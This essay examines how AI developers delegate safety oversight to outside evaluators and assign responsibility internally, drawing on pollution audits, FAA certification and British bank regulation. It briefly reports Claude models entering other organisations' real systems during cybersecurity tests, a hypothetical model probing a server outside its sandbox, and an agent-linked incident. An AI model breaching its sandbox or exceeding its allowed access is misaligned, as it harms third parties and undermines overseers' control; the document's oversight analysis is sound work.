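An overseer that lacks experts can delegate part of its work to outsiders, who may also have fewer ties to the company than the company's employees do. The risk of delegating depends on whether the overseer hands over a test, a judgement or a decision. For example, measuring how often a model gives useful answers about biological weapons is a test, concluding from the results that the danger is low is a judgement, and releasing the model is a decision.

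Tests are the safest work to delegate because a second laboratory can repeat them. Judgements are harder to check, since competent people can read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

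AI developers that delegate oversight work have mostly kept the decisions for themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside laboratories use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability, and that this supplements the company's own evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. A worrying outside result can therefore influence OpenAI's decision but doesn't determine it.

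### What the written terms must settle

These arrangements began informally. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots, and called for formal arrangements with commitments on access. A written delegation needs to settle at least these matters:

- **Scope:** which models, stages of development and company practices the outsider may examine, and who can add to them.
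- **Access:** which systems, records and employees the outsider can reach, and on what grounds the company may refuse.
- **Selection and pay:** who chooses the outsider, approves its team, pays for the work and can end the contract.
- **Recipients:** who receives the full findings, and whether management sees them first.
- **Stopping:** who can halt a test that becomes dangerous, and whether the outsider can halt anything else.
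- **Publication:** what the outsider may publish, and what the company may remove.
- **Liability:** who pays if the work harms someone or misses a danger.
- **Remaining duty:** which person or committee at the company must read the findings and respond to them.

The terms should also cover whether the outsider may delegate the work further. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site at OpenAI. The investigators had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their own report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

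Delaware law gives directors a reason to commission outside work even if they don't intend to use it. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely on outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. A committee could reduce its legal risk by ordering a report that none of its members understood. A written duty to answer each finding would make that harder.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

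The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required regular audits by private firms at plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the auditors' incentives there in several ways:

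- chance decided which auditor went to which plant;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other teams repeated a sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The reform also led plants to reduce their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

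This is much stronger evidence than the studies of audit committee charters, because careful companies couldn't choose the better system for themselves. However, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the main comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. For example, assigning auditors at random might have achieved little if nobody had repeated their measurements.

A simple calculation shows why repeat measurements matter. Suppose an auditor gains G in future business from a flattering report, has a probability p of getting caught, and loses L if that happens. Lying pays only if

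G > p × L

In a hypothetical case where a falsely flattering report is worth $200,000 to the auditor and another team rechecks one report in five, the auditor must face a loss of more than $1 million if caught for honesty to be more profitable. Rechecking half the reports would lower that threshold to $400,000. Someone other than the audited company needs to impose the loss, since that company benefits from the lie.

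AI developers could borrow the method by giving a second team a random sample of the same test records. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. A chimney's emissions are also easier to compare with a standard than evidence that a model is deceiving its developers. The Gujarat results are therefore more relevant to well-defined tests than to broad judgements about risk.

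### Aircraft certification at Boeing

In Gujarat, outsiders measured pollution, but the regulator still decided how to punish violations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), America's aviation regulator, has delegated much more. It authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to determine on its behalf whether parts of a design meet its safety rules. These employees may understand the aircraft better than the FAA does, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. The main argument for the system is that the FAA has too few staff to do all the work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would require roughly 10,000 more employees.

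Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Several official inquiries then examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft.

In October 2019, a joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. Different officials had received fragments of information about the software, so they had trouble seeing its full effect. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

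In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the House transportation committee found that some Boeing employees who did oversight work for the FAA knew about a troubling simulator test but didn't tell the agency. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly. The committee also criticised FAA managers who had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

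The FAA might have missed the problem even if it had done the work itself, because its engineers could also have misunderstood MCAS. Air travel also became much safer during decades in which the agency relied on delegation. But the inquiries found that the FAA had delegated work without keeping enough knowledge of it to notice when something important was missing, a weakness that better drafting alone wouldn't fix.

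Congress kept the system but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work or stop them from talking to the agency. Before delegating certain findings about a critical system, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

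Later reviews suggest that the new rules helped but didn't remove the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make interference less likely, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. The FAA has also taken back some delegated work. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it restored part of that authority only in September 2025.

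OpenAI's safety committee, which has no known analysts of its own, could likewise fail to notice what an outside evaluator's report left out.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Separating the outsiders' tests from the public decision is sensible, but the agency would need enough experts of its own to question those tests.

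### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, without waiting for legislation, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, under which the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training of models and the finished products. Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

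The companies then had to agree on terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including the research groups METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The table compares three of the arrangements.

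| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have them, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected alignment tests and past records |
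| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish no results about internal-only models |

METR's arrangement is the closest to what the companies promised. Anthropic also plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

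These publication rights were tested three weeks after the announcement, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

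That is a legitimate concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic accelerates its research could make the risk worse. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they can't check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions, so they have to trust its judgement. An oversight committee with access to the full report could do that check for them.

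Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. If talks with OpenAI's executives don't settle a disagreement over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. Direct reporting to the committee may be the most useful term in any of the published arrangements, because it provides information that management hasn't filtered. However, the published terms don't oblige the committee to respond.

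### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report which requests the company refused, so a refusal would at least hurt OpenAI's reputation.

METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Mother Jones points to. For now it covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

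The limits on talking to employees are probably more serious than the short schedules. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders see what they are missing. For example, some staff noticed the agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack, and an outsider who never met those employees might not have known what to ask for.

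OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. It expects to deepen the relationships over time, which could happen, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes its work as a step towards the full arrangement, and says the right to explain its own limits publicly is essential.

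Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes another condition, under which Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from people who might be criticising their managers.

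Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme breaks Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the evaluators' main job. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will help OpenAI's researchers understand and debug models during training. That may make the models safer, but it is closer to technical assistance than oversight.

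He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's public promise. Former employees in a dispute with the company may not be neutral. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, remaining employees could become more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

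### Who pays and who can end the work

Gujarat's experience suggests that outsiders need financial protection from the company they assess. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it could probably withstand losing access to one developer.

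Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic, but the people who run the joint business have a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

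Nonprofits also have ties to AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR isn't meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it holds.

Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the law, so a bank can't dismiss them when it dislikes their findings. METR's influence comes mainly from publishing, which still has some value. NPR reports that METR's findings on Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation.

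### The White House accord and the audit laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, and the companies choose their own auditors.

The accord is also general enough for a narrow assessment to count. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new projects support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI may well be right, but a reader of the accord might have expected an auditor to examine all the important controls. The board committee could help if it, rather than management, chose the auditor and set the scope, as audit committees have done for company accounts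 since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, includes audit duties for AI developers. A duty to obtain an audit makes it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny, but it wouldn't solve the problem in Gujarat, where every plant already had an auditor. The law also has to address who selects the auditor, who pays and who checks the work.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits over harm, which would give them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but a company could still hire an honest one to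 examine only its safest model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with the choice of evaluator. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but how well it works depends on how thorough a search the regulator requires.

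### Who answers when a delegated test causes harm?

A test can itself be dangerous. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude models had got into the real systems of other organisations during cybersecurity tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic disclosed the incidents, and Tom's Guide reports that METR is investigating them.

Anthropic was still responsible for the safety of the arrangement after it hired a contractor, because it had developed the models and had the tests done for its own purposes. The contractor, Irregular, also had duties. If it had agreed to isolate the tests and failed to do so, it could be liable to Anthropic. The two companies could agree on how to divide the cost of an accident, but their agreement wouldn't normally prevent the organisations that suffered the intrusion from bringing claims against either of them.

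It is less clear who in the arrangement was responsible for preventing the harm. A company might assume a specialist contractor has checked the isolation, while the contractor assumes the company has approved it. A written delegation should name one person who confirms the isolation before the test begins, and another who watches the test and can stop it at any time. The charter can then require the overseer to have both names before allowing the test to start.

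These terms matter more when a contractor works for several developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among the organisations that had tested its o3 model. A shared contractor can bring lessons from one developer to another, but a fault in its methods could affect both. The contract should therefore require the contractor to warn its other clients promptly if a test escapes its limits, even if the client involved would prefer to keep the incident confidential.

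## Do responsibility matrices improve conduct?

Naming one person to confirm that a test is isolated, and another who can stop it, is a small version of a responsibility matrix. The full version, commonly called RACI after the initials of its roles, is a table that lists an organisation's tasks and assigns people to up to four roles for each. The responsible person (R) does the work. The accountable person (A) answers for the result and makes the final decision on it. Consulted people (C) give their opinion beforehand, and informed people (I) are told the outcome.

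Any number of people can do the work, give opinions or receive reports, but each task should have exactly one accountable person, who may also do the work.

### A matrix for an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer with a safety committee on its board writes the following first draft.

| Task | Test engineers | Head of safety | Head of research | Chief executive | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
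| Classify a model's capability | R | A | C | I | I |
| Approve a release | I | C | R | A | C |
| Halt a running test | R | A | A | I | I |
| Commission an outside evaluation | I | R, A | C | I | C |
| Tell the committee of an incident | R | C | C | I | I |

The third row has two accountable people. One Saturday an engineer sees a model probing a server outside its sandbox and messages both of them. The head of research assumes the head of safety will decide, since it is a safety problem. The head of safety assumes the head of research, who knows the test better, would already have stopped it if the problem were serious. Neither replies, and the test keeps running. It would also keep running if they replied but disagreed, because the engineer would have no valid order to stop it.

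Making a second person accountable can make things worse if each relies on the other to act. In a hypothetical example, one person alone would halt a dangerous test 80% of the time. If two people are accountable and each acts only half the time, at least one of them acts in 75% of cases. Two people do better than one only if each still acts more than about 55% of the time. If neither relaxed at all, they would halt 96% of such tests, so a second person is a valuable backup. The company can keep that benefit by letting several people stop a test while making only one of them accountable for the decision.

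The last row has no accountable person. The engineers are supposed to write the report, but they don't normally deal with directors, so they send a draft to the two heads for comment. Each head comments and considers the job done. The committee then learns about the incident from a journalist, even though nobody has broken a rule.

The draft's other problems are harder to see because the rows that contain them follow the rule. The head of safety commissions the outside evaluation that will check his classification of the model. The draft lists the committee as "consulted" on releases, although its charter may give it an approval right. RACI has no letter for consent, so a company that copies its charter into the standard format can reduce an approval right to a right to give an opinion. The corrected version adds a column for consent.

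| Task | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed | Consent needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a model's capability | Test engineers | Head of safety | Head of research | Chief executive, committee | Nobody |
| Approve a release | Head of research | Chief executive | Head of safety | Test engineers | Safety committee |
| Halt a running test | Any engineer on duty | Head of safety, or a named deputy when he is away | Nobody | Head of research, chief executive, committee | Nobody to stop; the committee to restart after an escape |
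| Commission an outside evaluation | The committee's analyst | Committee chair | Heads of safety and research | Chief executive | Nobody |
| Tell the committee of an incident | Engineer who found it | An incident officer who doesn't run tests | Nobody | Chief executive | Nobody |

On the same Saturday, the engineer would now stop the test before calling the head of safety. The incident officer would have to tell the committee and could not blame the delay on someone else's comments.

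### Statements of responsibilities at British banks

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to write something close to a responsibility matrix. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped blame for the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and that nobody is accountable unless responsibility rests with an individual.

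The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A firm identifies its most senior decision-makers, including the chairs of its main board committees, and needs a regulator's approval for each. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. Some duties come with the job, such as the finance chief's duty to report to the board on the firm's finances. The firm must also allocate prescribed responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing. A firm-wide map sets out all its management arrangements so that a supervisor can look for gaps and overlaps.

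Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for and take care when they delegate. If a delegated task goes wrong, a manager who gave it to a competent colleague and checked on it has a defence, but one who never asked about it probably doesn't.

The regime lets a firm assign a prescribed responsibility to more than one senior manager, which makes it looser than a matrix. Its enforcement is much stronger, because the regulators can fine people who neglect the responsibilities in their statements.

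### What the 2020 evaluation found

The PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms. Of those that responded, 96% said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, and so did 94% of senior managers. Some firms gave examples, including better handovers between senior staff and clearer board responsibilities. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

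Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. A bigger concern is that the PRA conducted the survey. A bank has little to gain from telling its regulator that its rules don't work, and the PRA advised some caution for this reason.

The evaluation also cites a survey by an independent body, the Banking Standards Board, which asked bank employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to give answers that please the regulator. But the survey expanded to a wider group of employees over those years, and there was no comparable group of banks outside the regime.

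The evidence from firms' actions is weaker. Firms must notify the regulator when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, about one for every 490 senior management posts, a number it called modest. Firms also cut managers' bonuses after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the data didn't show that the regime had led to more of these cuts.

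The regime most clearly changed how supervisors talked to banks. In letters after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asked a bank to name the senior manager responsible for dealing with each main risk. A supervisor can then ask that person about progress at the next meeting, which is difficult when the whole management team is responsible. An AI developer's safety committee could also ask for a named manager for each risk, without a law requiring it.

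### How few cases followed

The regulators have rarely punished anyone under the new rules. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports 64 investigations and one enforcement action, based on figures a consultancy obtained from the FCA through a freedom of information request in 2023. Later figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) show that from 2022 to October 2024 the FCA took action in two cases against senior managers and closed 28 without any. It opened 11 cases in 2023 but only one in the first ten months of 2024. Its chair told a House of Lords committee that the FCA used to investigate almost every case that came in.

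The PRA's first case under its conduct rules for senior managers was against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. It fined him £81,620 over a 2018 move to a new computer system that disrupted services to customers, according to the law firm Linklaters. The two regulators had already fined TSB itself about £48.5 million. The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808 for failings that included not taking reasonable steps to control the business. The legal news site JD Supra counts this as only the third successful action by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

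In another case, closer to the last row of the matrix, the FCA learned from a Spanish-language newspaper article that the accounts of Carlos Fuenmayor, a senior manager at BancTrust, had been blocked. When the FCA asked the firm about the article, Fuenmayor contributed to the reply, which didn't mention the blocked accounts. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that the FCA concluded he had broken the rule requiring senior managers to disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to know. His personal duty to report didn't ensure that he told the FCA, but it gave the FCA grounds to act against him.

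The small number of enforcement cases doesn't prove that the regime failed. Managers may have behaved better because they feared punishment, and the PRA says it uses the regime mainly in routine supervision. But managers could stop fearing a punishment that regulators almost never impose. An AI developer's internal matrix would have even weaker enforcement, unless the company tied pay or promotion to the duties listed in it.

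Australia has a similar regime for banks. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that the regime made executives feel more accountable, which they associated with more careful, deliberate thinking. They also interviewed the executives' subordinates, a useful check on the executives' claims. In an earlier article, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, they noted that the regulator had not yet brought any enforcement action. They expected accountability to come mainly from boards, as it had at Westpac, whose chief executive left after a money-laundering scandal.

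This evidence does not isolate the effect of writing responsibilities down. The Bank for International Settlements compared six financial authorities and found that all of them support individual accountability with other measures, such as conduct rules for all staff, protection for whistleblowers and guidance on pay. If bankers became more careful, the threat to their bonuses may have contributed more than the written statements did.

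### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government and both regulators set out to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) confirms that the government will repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set the requirements in their own rules. The government also plans to let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval. Both changes need an act of Parliament.

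Most respondents to the government's consultation supported the repeal. They complained about having to update statements for minor matters such as temporary delegation or a change in reporting lines. Some disagreed, arguing that the legal requirement stops firms from diluting responsibilities through inconsistent internal arrangements. Most of the named respondents were financial firms or their trade associations, which bear the cost of the paperwork, so their support was predictable. They could still be right, because a manager who has to revise a statement every few weeks may stop taking it seriously.

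The regulators could make smaller changes without waiting for Parliament. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) lets firms submit updated statements and maps within a six-month window, and firms need to submit only the latest version. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) covers the same documents, and most of its changes also took effect on 24 April 2026. A six-month delay may be tolerable at a bank whose structure seldom changes, but at an AI developer a team could form, run a dangerous test and dissolve within that time. The committee would therefore need to see each change before the test it affects.

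The PRA also changed the rule for when a senior manager is unexpectedly absent. A firm can still appoint a stand-in without approval, but it now has to apply for approval within 12 weeks, whereas previously it had to obtain approval in that time. The stand-in must follow the same conduct rules as a permanent senior manager. Many firms wanted about 24 weeks, but the PRA refused because it feared that unfilled roles would leave gaps in accountability. A matrix for dangerous tests needs a much stricter rule on absences, since even one night without an accountable person could be too long.

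### Evidence on role clarity

Research on role ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about what one's job requires, is older and broader than the banking evidence. Tubre and Collins (2000) combined earlier studies of how role ambiguity relates to job performance. Such studies can support at most the claim that understanding their duties helps people perform better, and even there, competent managers may be the reason for both. They don't show that a responsibility matrix makes duties clearer, and it may not if it is only a table in a shared folder.

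A direct test would give a matrix to randomly chosen hospital wards or project teams and compare their mistakes with those of the others. The studies of banks in Britain and Australia don't do this, and they concern laws with penalties, so there is little direct evidence here that matrices themselves improve conduct. The best reason to use a matrix is that it takes little effort to draw up and can help people find gaps in responsibility before an accident happens.

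Personal liability may also make recruitment harder. Some firms told the PRA that they had trouble recruiting senior managers from information technology and digital services, where people are less familiar with such liability, though competition for those skills was part of the reason. The PRA had no data that could settle the matter. AI safety experts are also scarce, and some might prefer an advisory job to one in which they answer personally for a model's behaviour.

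### How OpenAI allocates responsibility

The safety chapter of the European code of practice commits the developers that sign it to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. It distinguishes between overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and assuring that the process works. This division resembles a responsibility matrix, in which the accountable person is the closest equivalent to the risk owner. But it assigns only broad functions, so a company could follow it without deciding who may halt a test outside working hours.

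OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allocates responsibility mostly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. From this allocation, a regulator can learn which company to contact but not which person made a decision.

The older Preparedness Framework is more specific. The table compares the two, using Not For Private Gain's account of the older one.

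| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, is responsible for determining this | A "holistic judgment", with nobody named as making it |
| Whether safeguards are sufficient | The same group is responsible for determining this | The group makes recommendations |
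| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Models covered | Includes models used only inside the company | Mainly released models, and internal ones in some cases |

The newer framework names no accountable person for most of the five tasks in the worked example. A model "may be approved" for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI doesn't specify who approves it. Response teams contain incidents, and a separate incident plan, which may well name individuals, governs which internal teams hear about them. The framework doesn't mention telling the SSC about an incident.

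The framework is much clearer about how it can be amended. It lists the officers who may propose a change and puts the legal department in charge of the process. OpenAI must present material changes to both the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight". Neither has an express right to reject a change, and each could assume that the other has examined it.

The newer framework refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details on who governs deployment. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI can therefore reply that the two should be read together, which is fair as long as the older text is accurate. But that text predates the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't reflect the existence of two OpenAI entities or the SSC's place on the nonprofit's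 board. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to update its safeguards in the framework. Until it also updates the roles, the newer framework will refer readers to an outdated description of the company.

### Writing authority down does not create it

The main objection to a responsibility matrix is that it records authority without creating any. A company can write "accountable" beside the head of safety's name and still give the passwords, the budget and the final say to the head of research. OpenAI's Irish directors may be in a similar position if they oversee models that engineers in California build and test. A matrix can even do harm when a test goes wrong, because the person it lists as accountable may have had no power to prevent the failure.

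The objection is correct, and the British regime partly reflects it. A senior manager's power comes from the job, and regulators judge managers by what they could reasonably have done. At an AI developer, the power has to come from a charter, a contract or control over the computers. The company should therefore settle these first, then write the matrix and check every accountable entry against them.

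A matrix is most useful for finding decisions that no one has been assigned. A charter can refer to "the company" or "management" without anyone noticing that no particular person has to act, but an empty cell in a table is obvious. The Hugging Face incident involved at least one such decision, when responders advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't required. A matrix would not have improved their judgement, but it could have shown them whose decision it was, and an investigator could later have asked that person what they knew.

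A company can check the entries in its matrix with a drill. Someone starts a harmless test run at night, reports a fake escape, and records how long the accountable person takes to answer and how long the run takes to stop. If the head of safety orders a stop but the run continues because only the research team can shut it down, the company needs to change who controls the machines before it changes the matrix.

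## How do mandates drift?

Mandate drift is a growing gap between what an oversight body's charter requires and what the body does, or a gradual change in the charter itself. The body may take on more than the charter covers or do less than it requires. Someone may rewrite the charter, or leave it unchanged as circumstances change. A drill can expose a responsibility matrix that no longer matches who controls the machines, but the charter behind it usually becomes inaccurate more slowly and less obviously.

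### Drift outside AI

American research ethics boards went beyond their rules for years. Federal regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and under them boards should not count a study's long-range effects on public policy as a risk. Many boards still reviewed oral history projects, in which a historian interviews willing people about their lives. A board can expect blame if it fails to review a project that turns out to be harmful, but an unnecessary review mostly burdens the researcher. In 2017 the government revised the regulations to expressly exclude oral history, journalism and biography.

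The World Bank's tasks widened through interpretation. Governments founded it in 1944 to finance reconstruction and development, and its articles of agreement forbid it to interfere in politics or to weigh anything but economic considerations. In the 1990s the bank began to work against corruption, arguing that corruption harms economic growth. Corruption probably does harm growth, but so does much of what governments do, so a limit read this way excludes very little. The bank's own executive directors settle disputes about what the articles mean. They represent the member governments, which often want the bank to do more.

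A mandate can also shrink in practice without any change to its text, as happened with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The treaty provides for seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments, partly because it thought the body had exceeded its mandate, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a new case. A government that can't get the votes to change a text can still block appointments or withhold the money or information a body needs to carry out its mandate. A body that takes on too much may give its opponents a reason to do this.

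In November 2025, Norway's parliament changed the rules of the country's sovereign wealth fund, pausing new ethical exclusions while the government prepared new guidelines. American technology companies had become a large part of the fund, and ministers feared that the existing rules would force it to sell its shares in some of them over their business with Israel. The people who can amend an ethical rule have the most reason to do so when it forbids something valuable. Parliament acted openly and for a limited time, which makes the change easier to defend than if the fund had quietly stopped applying its rules.

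In Britain, each government department is supposed to agree a framework document with each public body it sponsors, covering the body's purpose, powers and accountability. The National Audit Office has found that departments let some of these documents go out of date. A public body's staff can usually work around an old document, so updating it is rarely urgent. The document matters again in a dispute, when the two sides may find it describes committees or duties that no longer exist.

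### Measuring drift

Counting a body's meetings or decisions won't show whether it is drifting. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety committee's charter covers 50 matters a year and the committee has time for 40, whether or not they fall under the charter.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Covered matters the committee handles | 30 | 20 |
| Other matters it handles | 10 | 20 |
| Share of covered matters handled | 60% | 40% |
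| Share of its work outside the charter | 25% | 50% |

The committee is equally busy in both years, but in the second it decides matters outside its charter and misses some that the charter assigns to it. To calculate these shares, an outsider needs a list of the committee's decisions and an estimate of the matters it never saw. Changes to a charter's text are easier to measure, because anyone with both versions can compare them. If the text has not changed, the simplest measures are the time since its last review and the number of statements in it that are no longer true.

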